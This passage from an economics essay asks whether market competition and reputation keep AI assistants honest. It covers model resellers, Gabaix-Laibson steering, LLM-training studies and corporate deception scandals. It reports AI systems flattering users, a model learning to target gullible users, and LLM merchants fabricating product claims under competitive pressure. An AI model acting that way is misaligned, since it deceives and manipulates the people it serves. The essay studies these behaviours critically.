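Showing that a lemons market exists would take more than finding deceptive assistants on sale. Buyers would have to pay about the same for good and bad products, and their suspicion would have to lower what they were willing to pay for all of them. Most importantly, honest suppliers would have to leave, or stop being honest, because the price no longer covered their costs. Laboratory markets such as the one in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), where people chose among good and bad AI systems, can't establish any of this for real products.

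The closest real case is the unofficial resale of access to language models. OpenAI, Google and other providers don't serve every country, and some customers find their prices too high, so resellers offer what they say is the same model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by comparing the answers to a set of prompts with how different models are known to respond.

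In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the advertised model. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but the answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The method is not perfect. Also, in four of the 11 cases the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so not every mismatch suggests that the reseller was saving money.

Some services passed this test and still performed badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. In credence-goods terms, that would be both undertreatment and overcharging.

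The researchers found no significant relationship between a reseller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a moderate one. Buyers had little besides price to judge a reseller by, since 15 of the 17 services were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

Buyers in this market therefore can't see quality or infer it from prices, but nobody has shown that this is driving honest resellers out. Four of the 17 services have closed, but there is no evidence that they were more honest than the others or that distrust had lowered their prices. Some other resellers now use badges to say that their models have passed verification, and independent websites offer to test the models. Akerlof expected uncertainty about quality to lead to guarantees, brand names and licences. These badges and tests serve a similar purpose, if buyers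 can trust them.

The evidence for consumer assistants is weaker still. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known brands, so a customer who feels cheated knows which company to leave. A scandal would help show whether users can tell companies apart. If they can't, proof that one assistant deceives people should reduce demand for all of them, but if they can, its rivals should gain customers.

No published evidence shows a company giving up on honesty because users could not recognise it. The nearest example is the "Code Orange" at OpenAI over the weak appeal of its safer model, GPT-5. But some users had noticed at once that GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o, and they wanted GPT-4o back, which was the more flattering model.

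## Whether competition rewards or punishes deception

An honest firm losing customers to deceptive rivals could tell those customers what the rivals are doing. Some economists expected this to keep markets honest. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could win business by pricing everything openly and telling buyers the total they would pay. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed why that may fail.

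### Why exposing a rival may not win its customers

Gabaix and Laibson studied products with an extra cost that buyers can overlook, such as ink for a printer. They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Naive buyers ignore the extra cost and compare advertised prices. Sophisticated buyers foresee it and take steps to avoid it, such as printing in black and white.

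An assistant that steers purchases has a hidden cost of this kind. Suppose it costs $10 a month per user to run, and half its users are naive. Each naive user overpays by $8 a month for what the assistant recommends, and the firm receives that $8. This brings in an average of $4 per user, so competition pushes the subscription price down to $6. A naive user then pays $14 a month in total. A sophisticated user pays $6 and spends the equivalent of $1 checking the advice, for a total of $7.

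An honest rival with the same running costs has to charge $10, and naive users see only that it is more expensive. If the rival explains the steering to a naive user, that user can keep the $6 assistant and start checking its advice. This saves the user $7 a month and costs the steering firm $8, but the honest rival gains no customer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The steering firm has no reason to educate its users either, because it loses $4 a month on each sophisticated one.

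Competition leaves the steering firm with no extra profit, since it passes the $4 on to users through a lower price. But a manager who removed the steering would have to raise the price to $10 and would lose users to firms that still steer. Honest firms fail here because naive users suspect nothing and sophisticated users benefit from the low price that naive users subsidize, whereas in Akerlof's market buyers' suspicion drives honest sellers out.

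### When the honest firm can win

The low price depends on having enough naive users to fund it. If their share is a, the price is 10 − 8a dollars, and a sophisticated user who spends $1 on checking pays 11 − 8a. This is less than the honest firm's $10 only if more than one user in eight is naive. An honest firm could advertise to push the share below that level, but if half of all users are naive, it would have to get through to three quarters of the naive users. Even then, Gabaix and Laibson's analysis implies that the market could settle on either hidden or open charges.

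Checking the advice also has to be cheap. If half the users are naive, a sophisticated user stays with the $6 assistant as long as checking costs less than $4. A traveller can compare air fares in a few minutes, but a tenant might need a lawyer to check advice about a lease. An honest rival therefore has more to offer where advice is hard to check, although it will also find it harder to prove that its own advice is better.

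If nobody can avoid the steering, the steering firm collects $8 from every user and its price falls to $2. Each user then pays $10 in total, so even an educated user saves nothing by switching. The honest firm can win such users only if steering costs them more than it earns the steering firm, which seems likely in practice. In the flight-booking tests, following the advice would have cost a traveller about $750, while a 10% commission on a $1,350 ticket would have earned the site $135. If $8 of steering revenue cost each user $20, the steering firm's assistant would cost $22 a month in total, and an educated user would prefer to pay the honest firm $10.

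Naive users may also learn from experience. Suppose people buy a year's subscription, which costs $120 to supply, and naive users notice the steering after three months. By then the deceptive firm has earned $24 from each of them, or $12 averaged over all users, so it charges $108 for the subscription. A sophisticated user who spends $12 on checking over the year pays $120 in total, the same as at the honest firm. If naive users learn sooner, the honest firm becomes cheaper for sophisticated users. Gabaix and Laibson point to evidence that bank customers pay fewer avoidable fees the longer they have held an account. However, new customers keep arriving, people forget what they learned, and firms invent new hidden charges.

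Finally, sophisticated users get the low price only because the firm can't tell them apart from naive ones. A hotel usually can't, but an AI firm might, because its assistant processes what users write. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings learned to recognise gullible users. If a firm could identify sophisticated users and charged them $10, they would lose their reason to prefer it to an honest rival.

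### Training models to win customers

The firms in Gabaix and Laibson's model deliberately hide a cost. A firm might also end up with a deceptive assistant just by training it to sell. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source material.

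Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One method used only the version most of the audience preferred, and the other also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts the models wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows the percentage it flagged.

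| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
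| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but usually by little in absolute terms. Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. In their abstract, El and Zou report this as a 14.0% rise and pair it with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that sales figure comes from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, they similarly pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

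The small increase in Llama's misleading pitches may also be noise. GPT-4o ran each check three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training. The rise was larger, from 2.44% to 3.58%, with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography.

The results for disinformation are mixed. The check counted only numbers that did not appear in the source material. After training, Llama's social media posts added fewer such numbers, even though they won more often. Qwen's rate nearly tripled under the second method. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

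El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not that people preferred misleading ones. The test covered 49 products, so at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's descriptions would have been misleading. Qwen's results also suggest that deception can increase with almost no gain in sales. When El and Zou trained it on the audience's choices, its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, but its pitches beat the original model's only 50.08% of the time.

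Nobody in the simulation could punish a lie. One trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer who found that the case was not silicone might return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrication. The experiment covers only the first sale, when deception is most likely to be profitable. It is also weaker evidence about competition than its framing suggests, because the audience chose between two texts about the same product, and a monopolist that trained its assistant to sell could get the same result.

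### How biased rivals can serve a user well

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It showed that several biased assistants can together serve a user about as well as an unbiased one if their biases cancel out.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies each sell one drug, and we score each drug by its benefit to the patient. Each company cares about that benefit but adds 30 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Averaged over the two companies, each drug's score is its benefit to the patient plus 15 points, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the patient would, although neither company does.

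Suppose drug A would bring the patient 60 points and drug B 70, but both assistants recommend A. Company B could switch to honest advice, and the doctor would follow it, because the model assumes doctors know how good each assistant's advice is. The patient would gain 10 points and company B would gain 40, while company A would lose 20. Any change that helps the patient raises the companies' average payoff, so bad advice can't last, because at least one company always gains by replacing it.

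Collina and colleagues analyse a market in which the user tries all the assistants and picks the best. They assume that some weighted average of the providers' interests, plus a constant, matches the user's interests to within an error ε, whatever the user does and whatever the circumstances. They prove that once no provider can gain by changing its policy alone, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned assistant.

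The condition fails when all the providers share a bias. Suppose an industry body pays both companies a bonus worth 30 points whenever the patient takes either drug instead of exercising. Exercise is worth 80 points to the patient and to each company, but each company values drug B at 100, so neither gains by recommending exercise. Adding a third assistant with the same sponsor wouldn't help. The error ε is 15 points, so the theorem limits the patient's loss to 30, though the actual loss is 10.

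Rival firms' steering could cancel out or push users the same way. If one booking site favours one hotel chain and its rival favours another, their biases may largely cancel out. But both sites want the traveller to book something, so neither has much reason to suggest staying at home. Flattery is probably a shared bias too, because any assistant can gain from better ratings and more renewals. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo about competitive pressure suggests that rivalry can make such a bias harder to give up.

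The model leaves out one benefit of competition. Its drug companies care about what the doctor prescribes, but not about whose assistant the doctor uses. A company that sells subscriptions also wants customers to choose its assistant, so it might have the assistant recommend exercise if good advice attracted them. This would help patients only if customers could recognise good advice and wanted it.

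Collina and colleagues also tested how easily the condition might hold. In one test, they gave a language model 100 versions of a prompt asking it to rate films as an average viewer would. They measured the squared error of the ratings against real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted average of the 100 sets had an error more than 70% lower than the best single set. A simple average did worse than the best single set, so the result depends on finding the right weights. The test supports the idea that differing errors can cancel out, but it used opinions about films, and OpenAI's and Google's commercial interests may overlap much more than the errors in those ratings did.

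The biggest difference from Gabaix and Laibson's theory is what users know. Collina and colleagues assume that users understand each assistant's policy and draw the right conclusions from its advice, so these users would recognize steering immediately. Naive users don't compare the advice of competing assistants, because they don't know there is anything to compare.

### Competing platforms that all exaggerate

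Most users probably fall somewhere between these extremes and learn whom to trust as they go. Zheng, Hong and colleagues modelled this in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (November 2026). In their model, each person has an AI agent that asks several competing platforms for a recommendation and chooses among the answers. Every item has a true value to the user between 0 and 1. A platform can't change that value, but it can exaggerate it by closing some or all of the gap between the true value and 1. If it closes half the gap, an item worth 0.6 appears to be worth 0.8.

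If agents take these claims at face value, every platform claiming the maximum value of 1 is an equilibrium, because a platform that claimed less would be chosen less often. But the agent then can't use the claims to distinguish between items, so it picks at random. The user gets the average item, which may be worse than what their old platform would have recommended.

Zheng and colleagues then let each agent record how far each platform has exaggerated and subtract that amount from the platform's future claims. If a platform says that an item is worth 1 and the user finds it worth 0.6, the agent learns to deduct up to 0.4. Steady exaggeration does little harm because the agent can correct for it. Exaggeration that keeps changing is harder to correct for, and the guarantee that users will benefit weakens as this variation grows.

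Learning takes longer as the market grows, because each choice tests only one platform. The number of choices needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user moves from a single platform, whose items are worth 0.5, to a market with that platform and 31 others. One of the others offers items worth 1, 30 offer worthless items, and all the platforms claim the maximum value. Zheng and colleagues' formula implies that the user's first 16 choices will be worth less than 0.1 on average.

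In a simulated market with 16 platforms, keeping records made users better off on average than staying with their original platform, by 0.048 after 4,096 rounds, though about a third of users were still worse off. A second simulation used real Amazon product descriptions and estimated how well each product suited each user. Records again reduced the harm from exaggeration, but the average user did not clearly do better than on the original platform. The average user did gain when the products' value was estimated from customer ratings instead, so the benefit depends on how value is measured.

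The records work because users, after consuming an item, learn exactly what it was worth. This is a reasonable simplification for headphones but not for advice on whether to apologise after a quarrel. If an agent recorded how satisfied the user felt, the most flattering adviser would have an excellent record.

### Honesty as a selling point

Some AI companies advertise their honesty. On 4 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI confirmed that it would test ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free. It said users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and the answers would not contain unrequested product placements. At the same time, it launched a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign criticising OpenAI's decision, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's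 ChatGPT ad pivot*.

The campaign resembles the honest firm's strategy in Gabaix and Laibson's theory, and it could fail for the same reason. ChatGPT's ads are labeled and separate from the answers, so someone who learned about them from Anthropic might skip them and keep using ChatGPT. The pledge should appeal more to people who worry that ads will eventually affect the answers, because that influence would be much harder to avoid.

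Anthropic has at least shown that an AI company can grow quickly without ads. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The money came from subscriptions and usage-based fees, and the filing showed no sign of an ad business. These figures can't show how many customers chose Claude because of the pledge, since they may also have come for the quality of the models.

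A promise is informative only if a deceptive company would lose something by making or keeping it. Any company can say that its assistant is honest, just as every platform in Zheng and colleagues' model can claim the maximum. Going without visible ads is different because it means giving up revenue, and users would notice a breach as soon as an ad appeared. A secret payment for a favourable mention would be much harder for them to detect. Anthropic's pledge about sponsored links is therefore easier to believe without further evidence than its pledge about influence on the answers.

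The pledge currently costs Anthropic little compared with its revenue, which was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year. OpenAI's ad business was bringing in $1 billion a year in August, and one of that size would add roughly 2% to Anthropic's revenue. If ads drove away customers who accounted for 3% of existing revenue, Anthropic would lose more than it gained. But if OpenAI reaches its target of $100 billion a year from ads by 2030, the same calculation could lead Anthropic's managers to a very different conclusion.

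Anthropic has also left itself room to introduce ads. Its announcement says that if it needs to revisit its approach, it will be "transparent about our reasons for doing so". The company would therefore break its promise if it reversed the policy secretly, but not if it did so openly. A contract that let customers cancel and get a refund if ads appeared would bind it more tightly.

Much therefore depends on who runs the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share-sale filing that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share. With the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Outside shareholders who wanted ad revenue would thus struggle to force Anthropic to put ads in Claude, but the founders could decide to do so themselves. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) identifies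 it as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits but does not require them to keep Claude free of ads.

The pledge does not cover some ways of misleading users for profit, such as flattery. Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. In the announcement, Anthropic says that users, not advertisers, should initiate any dealings with other businesses, but it does not say whether it would accept a commission on the sale.

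## When fear for its reputation keeps a firm honest

A firm that breaks a promise of honesty loses nothing if its users never notice, and little if they notice but stay. Economists have worked out how much a firm must stand to lose before it will keep such a promise without legal pressure.

### The repeated-sales condition

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Klein and Leffler imagined a market where no court enforces promises about quality and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Customers learn a product's quality by using it and immediately tell everyone else, so a firm that cheats once can never again sell at the high-quality price. Even this threat doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because the firm then has no future profit to lose. Customers who understand this won't pay for quality they can't check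 before buying. The firm stays honest only if the price is far enough above its costs that future sales are worth more than the gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that good quality must sell at a premium above its cost. Suppose an honest firm earns a premium of m dollars each period. Deception adds g dollars a period until users find out, which happens with probability q in each period, and profit then falls to zero for good. If a dollar next period is worth D dollars today, the honest firm's profits are worth

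m + Dm + D²m + … = m/(1 − D)

The deceptive firm earns m + g now and has a 1 − q chance of being in the same position next period. Its value V is therefore m + g + D(1 − q)V, which gives

V = (m + g)/(1 − D + Dq)

Honesty pays if the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

g/m ≤ Dq/(1 − D)

In the earlier condition for profitable deception, the gain B is g, and the reputational loss R is Dm/(1 − D), today's value of all the premiums from the next period onwards.

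If a period is a year and D is 0.9, the limit on g/m is 4.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.09 when q is 0.01. For an assistant that earns an honest margin of $50 a year per user, flattery with a 50% chance of discovery each year is worth the risk only if it brings in more than $225 extra per user each year. That chance is, if anything, low for flattery as blatant as that of OpenAI's HH, which users noticed within days. Subtle steering with a 1% chance of discovery is worth the risk once it brings in more than $4.50 extra per user each year. A booking site that earned an extra $20 by moving a customer to a different hotel would pass that limit by doing so once every four years.

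The same condition gives the premium that customers must pay to keep a firm honest. In an earlier version of the theory, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), this premium equals the saving from cheating times the interest rate, divided by q, the chance that customers detect the cheating in each period. If D is 0.9, the interest rate is about 11%, and a firm that could save $10 per user by cheating needs a premium of $2.22 when q is 0.5 but $111 when q is 0.01. Few customers would pay $111 for protection against a small deception.

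The premium doesn't necessarily make honest firms rich. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to sell good products at the price of the worst ones because nobody trusts it yet, and the later premiums only repay that investment. Klein and Leffler add that firms may compete by spending on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising. On this view, Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign is mildly reassuring whatever its message, because the company would struggle to recover the cost if it lost its customers soon afterwards.

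The condition usually overstates the effect of reputation, because few firms lose all their profit when users learn of a deception. If discovery removes only a share s of future profit, the limit on g/m is multiplied by s. OpenAI withdrew HH after a public embarrassment, yet more than a billion people a week were using ChatGPT sixteen months later, so s was evidently far below 1.

Managers may also care less about the future than the firm's owners do. If a manager expects to change jobs soon and values next year's profit at half of this year's, D is 0.5 and the limit is q. Deception with a 50% chance of discovery then pays if it adds more than half the honest margin, instead of more than four and a half times that margin. Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both deceived people for years despite having valuable reputations to protect.

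### What companies lose when the truth comes out

Share prices offer one way to estimate the reputational loss, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 US enforcement actions for false financial accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value over the days when news of the misconduct came out.

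Part of that fall came from investors correcting a price that false accounts had inflated and expecting fines and lawsuits. For the 384 companies with enough data, Karpoff and colleagues estimate that the correction explains 24.5% of the total loss and legal penalties explain 8.8%. They attribute the remaining two thirds to reputation, a loss more than 7.5 times as large as the legal penalties.

When a company was caught inflating its value, it lost each inflated dollar plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from damage to its reputation. If a company could keep the dollar whenever it escaped detection, inflating its value would be profitable on average only if the chance of exposure was below about 25%. Nobody knows the real chance. There were about 40% as many enforcement actions as companies that corrected their published accounts, but neither count includes false accounts that were never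 discovered.

The reputational figure is what remains after subtracting the other estimates, so it also includes the cost of investigations and new financial controls. The victims were investors, who have professional analysts and a strong interest in a company's honesty. A person who asks an assistant for a quiet hotel has less expertise and less at stake.

Some of the cases in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) are closer to consumer deception. During the study period, British regulators normally announced a case only once, after finishing the investigation and setting the penalty, which made the market's reaction easier to measure. From 341 announcements between 2001 and January 2011, the researchers selected 40 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries and weren't affected by leaks or other news.

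In the 26 cases where the victims were customers or investors, share prices fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation account for only 0.31 percentage points of this, leaving a reputational loss of 2.31% of the company's value. Twelve of these cases involved mis-sold products or misleading advertisements, and most of the others involved late announcements to investors or poor protection of clients' money and data. The loss was no greater for misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, so it probably reflects damaged trust more than the end of a profitable practice.

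In the 14 cases where the victims were third parties, share prices rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. Most of these companies had weak controls against money laundering or had failed to report transactions properly, and their own customers had little reason to leave. Users may likewise have little reason to leave an AI whose flattery harms an outsider, such as the other person in a quarrel. The three economists conclude in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties when third parties are the victims, since the market doesn't punish that misconduct.

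The British figure also gives a rough estimate of s. If discovery costs a company 2.31% of its future profit, the limit on g/m falls from 4.5 to about 0.1 when q is 0.5, and from 0.09 to about 0.002 when q is 0.01. With a $50 margin, blatant flattery would be profitable if it earned more than about $5.20 per user each year, and subtle steering if it earned more than about 10 cents. An AI company that depends on a single assistant might lose a larger share, because many of the companies behind the British figure were large banks or insurers punished for the conduct of one part of the business.

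Both studies cover only companies that a regulator caught and named, so they measure the loss after exposure but not the chance of exposure. Subtle deception is profitable mainly because that chance is low.

### Offenders who find new customers

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating can't return to the market under another name. Financial advisers can do nearly that by changing employers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined the records of US advisers. Their database covers the 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015, according to Farrell's *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it*. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%.

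About half of financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs. But Egan, Matvos and Seru report in their 2016 draft of *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry, so about 72 of every 100 offenders keep advising or return to it. Past offenders were also five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so the employers who hired them took a considerable risk.

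Disciplinary records are public, but unsophisticated investors don't know they exist, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. Misconduct was concentrated at firms serving ordinary individuals, and in counties with high incomes, elderly populations and low levels of education. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms may specialise in misconduct and serve customers who don't check these records, while others use a clean record to attract customers who do. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because advisers in those counties may face more temptation or sell riskier products.

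An AI company could escape some of its bad reputation without changing its brand by retiring a distrusted model and giving the next one a new name. This is even easier for businesses that deploy the model, since a shop's customers rarely know which model is behind its assistant. If the assistant gets a bad reputation, the shop can rename it and keep the same sales instructions.

### When customers warn each other

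Customers have to look for advisers' records in a database, but the iPhone feature in Zinman and Zitzewitz's 2012 study put skiers' own observations alongside each resort's official report. The website SkiReport.com introduced the feature in January 2009, and many skiers posted conditions from the chairlift. Resorts then more or less stopped exaggerating.

Other things could have changed that winter, so the comparison between resorts is more convincing than the overall drop. First-hand reports increased sharply only at resorts with adequate AT&T data coverage, and exaggeration fell most at those same resorts. But the data end in May 2009, so they cover less than one full season after the change. Zinman and Zitzewitz's 2016 published version uses data from earlier winters, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

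Skiers could always see the real snow once they arrived. The app mattered because it let them tell people who had not yet chosen a resort. For a firm's reputation, q is therefore the chance that future customers hear about a deception, which can be much smaller than the chance that the deceived customer notices it.

Skiers were already suspicious before the app changed. On weekdays, visits to a resort's website rose when it reported more snow, but weekend reports brought no detectable increase, and resorts still exaggerated at weekends. Zinman and Zitzewitz suggest that resorts gained and risked very little by doing so. If so, a small increase in the risk was enough to stop them. Suspicion alone had not made the reports honest, perhaps because it applied to every resort and gave no single one a reason to change.

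### A marketplace that penalises complaints

An online marketplace can collect complaints and use them to reduce a dishonest seller's sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation where language models wrote listings for competing merchants, using products from real brand catalogues. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all fairly old at the time of the study in July 2026. Each model was given the rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and could add further claims, such as that the product was waterproof.

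Even when the models were told to list only genuine attributes, 63–80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure had no support in the product's full record. The paper's abstract describes this as fabrication in a majority of listings, but the percentage is of added claims, so it doesn't show how many listings contained a fabrication. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant had a distinctive product and high when rivals sold nearly the same thing.

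The experiment also gave the models conflicting orders. One form of pressure was to tell them that their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another was to tell them to ignore "generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the instruction to be honest. The rates show how poorly the models follow an honesty instruction when they are also told to win, but a shop that gave its assistant less extreme instructions might see much less fabrication.

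Rewording the honesty instruction rarely helped. The most effective wording was a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty. When the models were told to win, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but left it at 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty for a marketplace that sees complaints but can't check the products. Each seller has a rating between 0 and 1, and a lower rating brings fewer buyers. After each round, the rating recovers slightly and then falls by

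c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

where c sets the overall severity. A seller with a complaint rate below 7.5% pays no penalty. This allowance protects honest sellers, because about 5% of satisfied buyers in the simulation complain by mistake. If 17.5% of a seller's buyers complain, the penalty applies only to the ten points above the allowance. It is 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often about the same lie.

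Honest sellers kept all their sales with the allowance, 89% without it, and 91% under a simpler penalty proportional to all complaints. The penalty also protected buyers by reducing how many of them bought from sellers who continued to lie.

The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They were shown their falling ratings and sales but didn't link them to their false claims. Fabrication dropped only when the researchers followed a fall in the rating with a note that blamed the last change to the listing for the lower reputation and sales, and told the model to reverse it. When a version of this note stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of similar length, given at the same moments, had almost no effect. If the original note disappeared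 once the rating recovered, the false claims came back.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty because the note never mentions lying. But the note does order the model to reverse its last change, and a model that had just added false claims could remove them by obeying. The neutral note contained no such order, so the comparison can't separate concern for sales from obedience. A fairer test would tell the model that its rating had fallen and let it work out why.

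A company that trains an assistant on its long-run sales might not need a note, because training would make profitable answers more likely. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and their merchants ran for only six rounds in that part of the study. The simulation also generated complaints from a formula in which more fabrication reliably led to more complaints.

Real buyers may not notice a false claim that a product is organic. The researchers calculate that a liar with perfect judgment who stays just within the allowance misleads about 2% of buyers under the standard settings. This rises to about 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and the protection collapses when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. Flattery could be worse still, because if people complain more about criticism than about praise, the penalty would fall on the honest assistant.

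### Users who can't compare answers or won't leave

Reputation can work even when individual customers judge quality poorly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, showed that better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This requires that better products leave fewer customers unhappy on average. That is probably true of code that has to run, but better personal advice may leave more users unhappy, since users in the experiments on quarrels preferred the adviser that took their side.

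Word of mouth is also less informative when everyone gets a different answer. Skiers on the same slope can agree that there is no fresh snow, but two travellers who receive different hotel recommendations can't tell whether a commission explains the difference, because they asked about different dates and described different tastes. If an assistant steers a million people and one in a thousand suspects something, each of those thousand users has seen only one odd recommendation, which could easily be an honest mistake. They would have to pool their conversations to find the pattern, and few people want to publish what they have told an assistant.

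HH was easier to expose because its praise was so obviously absurd that a single screenshot could show the problem. A firm could further reduce the risk of exposure by deceiving only the people least likely to notice, as the small model trained on users' ratings learned to do.

Even users who discover a deception may stay, because switching takes time and effort. Zinman and Zitzewitz mention the long drives between neighbouring ski resorts, and having to learn a new mountain or persuade friends to go elsewhere. People who use an assistant may have taught it their preferences, stored years of conversations in it or adapted their work to its quirks, as some users of GPT-4o had. If they value the time and effort of switching at $100, a slant that costs them $20 a year is worth escaping only if they expect to use the assistant for more than five years.

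Switching costs let a firm charge more, which raises m, but they also reduce the share of profit it would lose after a scandal. Suppose they double the annual margin from $50 to $100 per user and reduce that share from half to a tenth. The firm then risks losing $10 a year per user instead of $25, so it has less reason to protect its reputation even though each user is worth twice as much.

Market power can also either strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to stay honest. Fierce price competition can make honesty harder to sustain, because a firm with no margin has no reason to protect its reputation. But a firm with no serious rivals keeps most of its customers whatever they think of it. In the British study, larger companies lost a smaller share of their value to reputational damage, though the result was only marginally significant and disappeared in some checks. Armour and colleagues explain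 it by how much investors already know about large companies, not by a lack of alternatives.

Klein and Leffler point out an offsetting advantage of size. Word of a large firm's cheating travels faster, because people are more likely to share information about a firm if their friends and family also buy from it. ChatGPT's huge audience probably also sped up the exposure of HH, because so many people could test it themselves.

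Business customers are probably the hardest to deceive for long. A company that connects its software to a model can send the same thousand questions to several providers, compare the answers and move its spending if one performs badly. That gives providers a stronger reason to be honest with developers than with the public. It may be one reason three of the four models compared in 2026 flattered more on their consumer websites than through the developers' interface.

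## What four earlier deceptive-sales scandals show

The risk to their reputations did not keep Wells Fargo or Volkswagen honest. British lenders mis-sold insurance on a huge scale, and the US government accused Amazon of signing people up for a subscription without their knowledge. Investigators in three of these cases obtained internal emails and memos that show how large companies reached such decisions. Economic models usually leave out this process by treating a firm as one person who weighs a gain against a cost.

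The evidence is stronger for some of these scandals than for others. Wells Fargo and Volkswagen admitted the facts below in agreements with US prosecutors, while Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The best official figures on British insurance cover the whole industry, so they can't show what the managers of any one bank knew.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

From 1998, the American bank Wells Fargo increasingly relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It told investors that it sold people only what they needed, and it regularly published the average number of products per household. But in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020, the bank admitted that the head of its retail division had pushed staff to sell large volumes, and that sales targets had risen nearly every year until 2013. By about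 2010, many people in the division thought the targets were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted.

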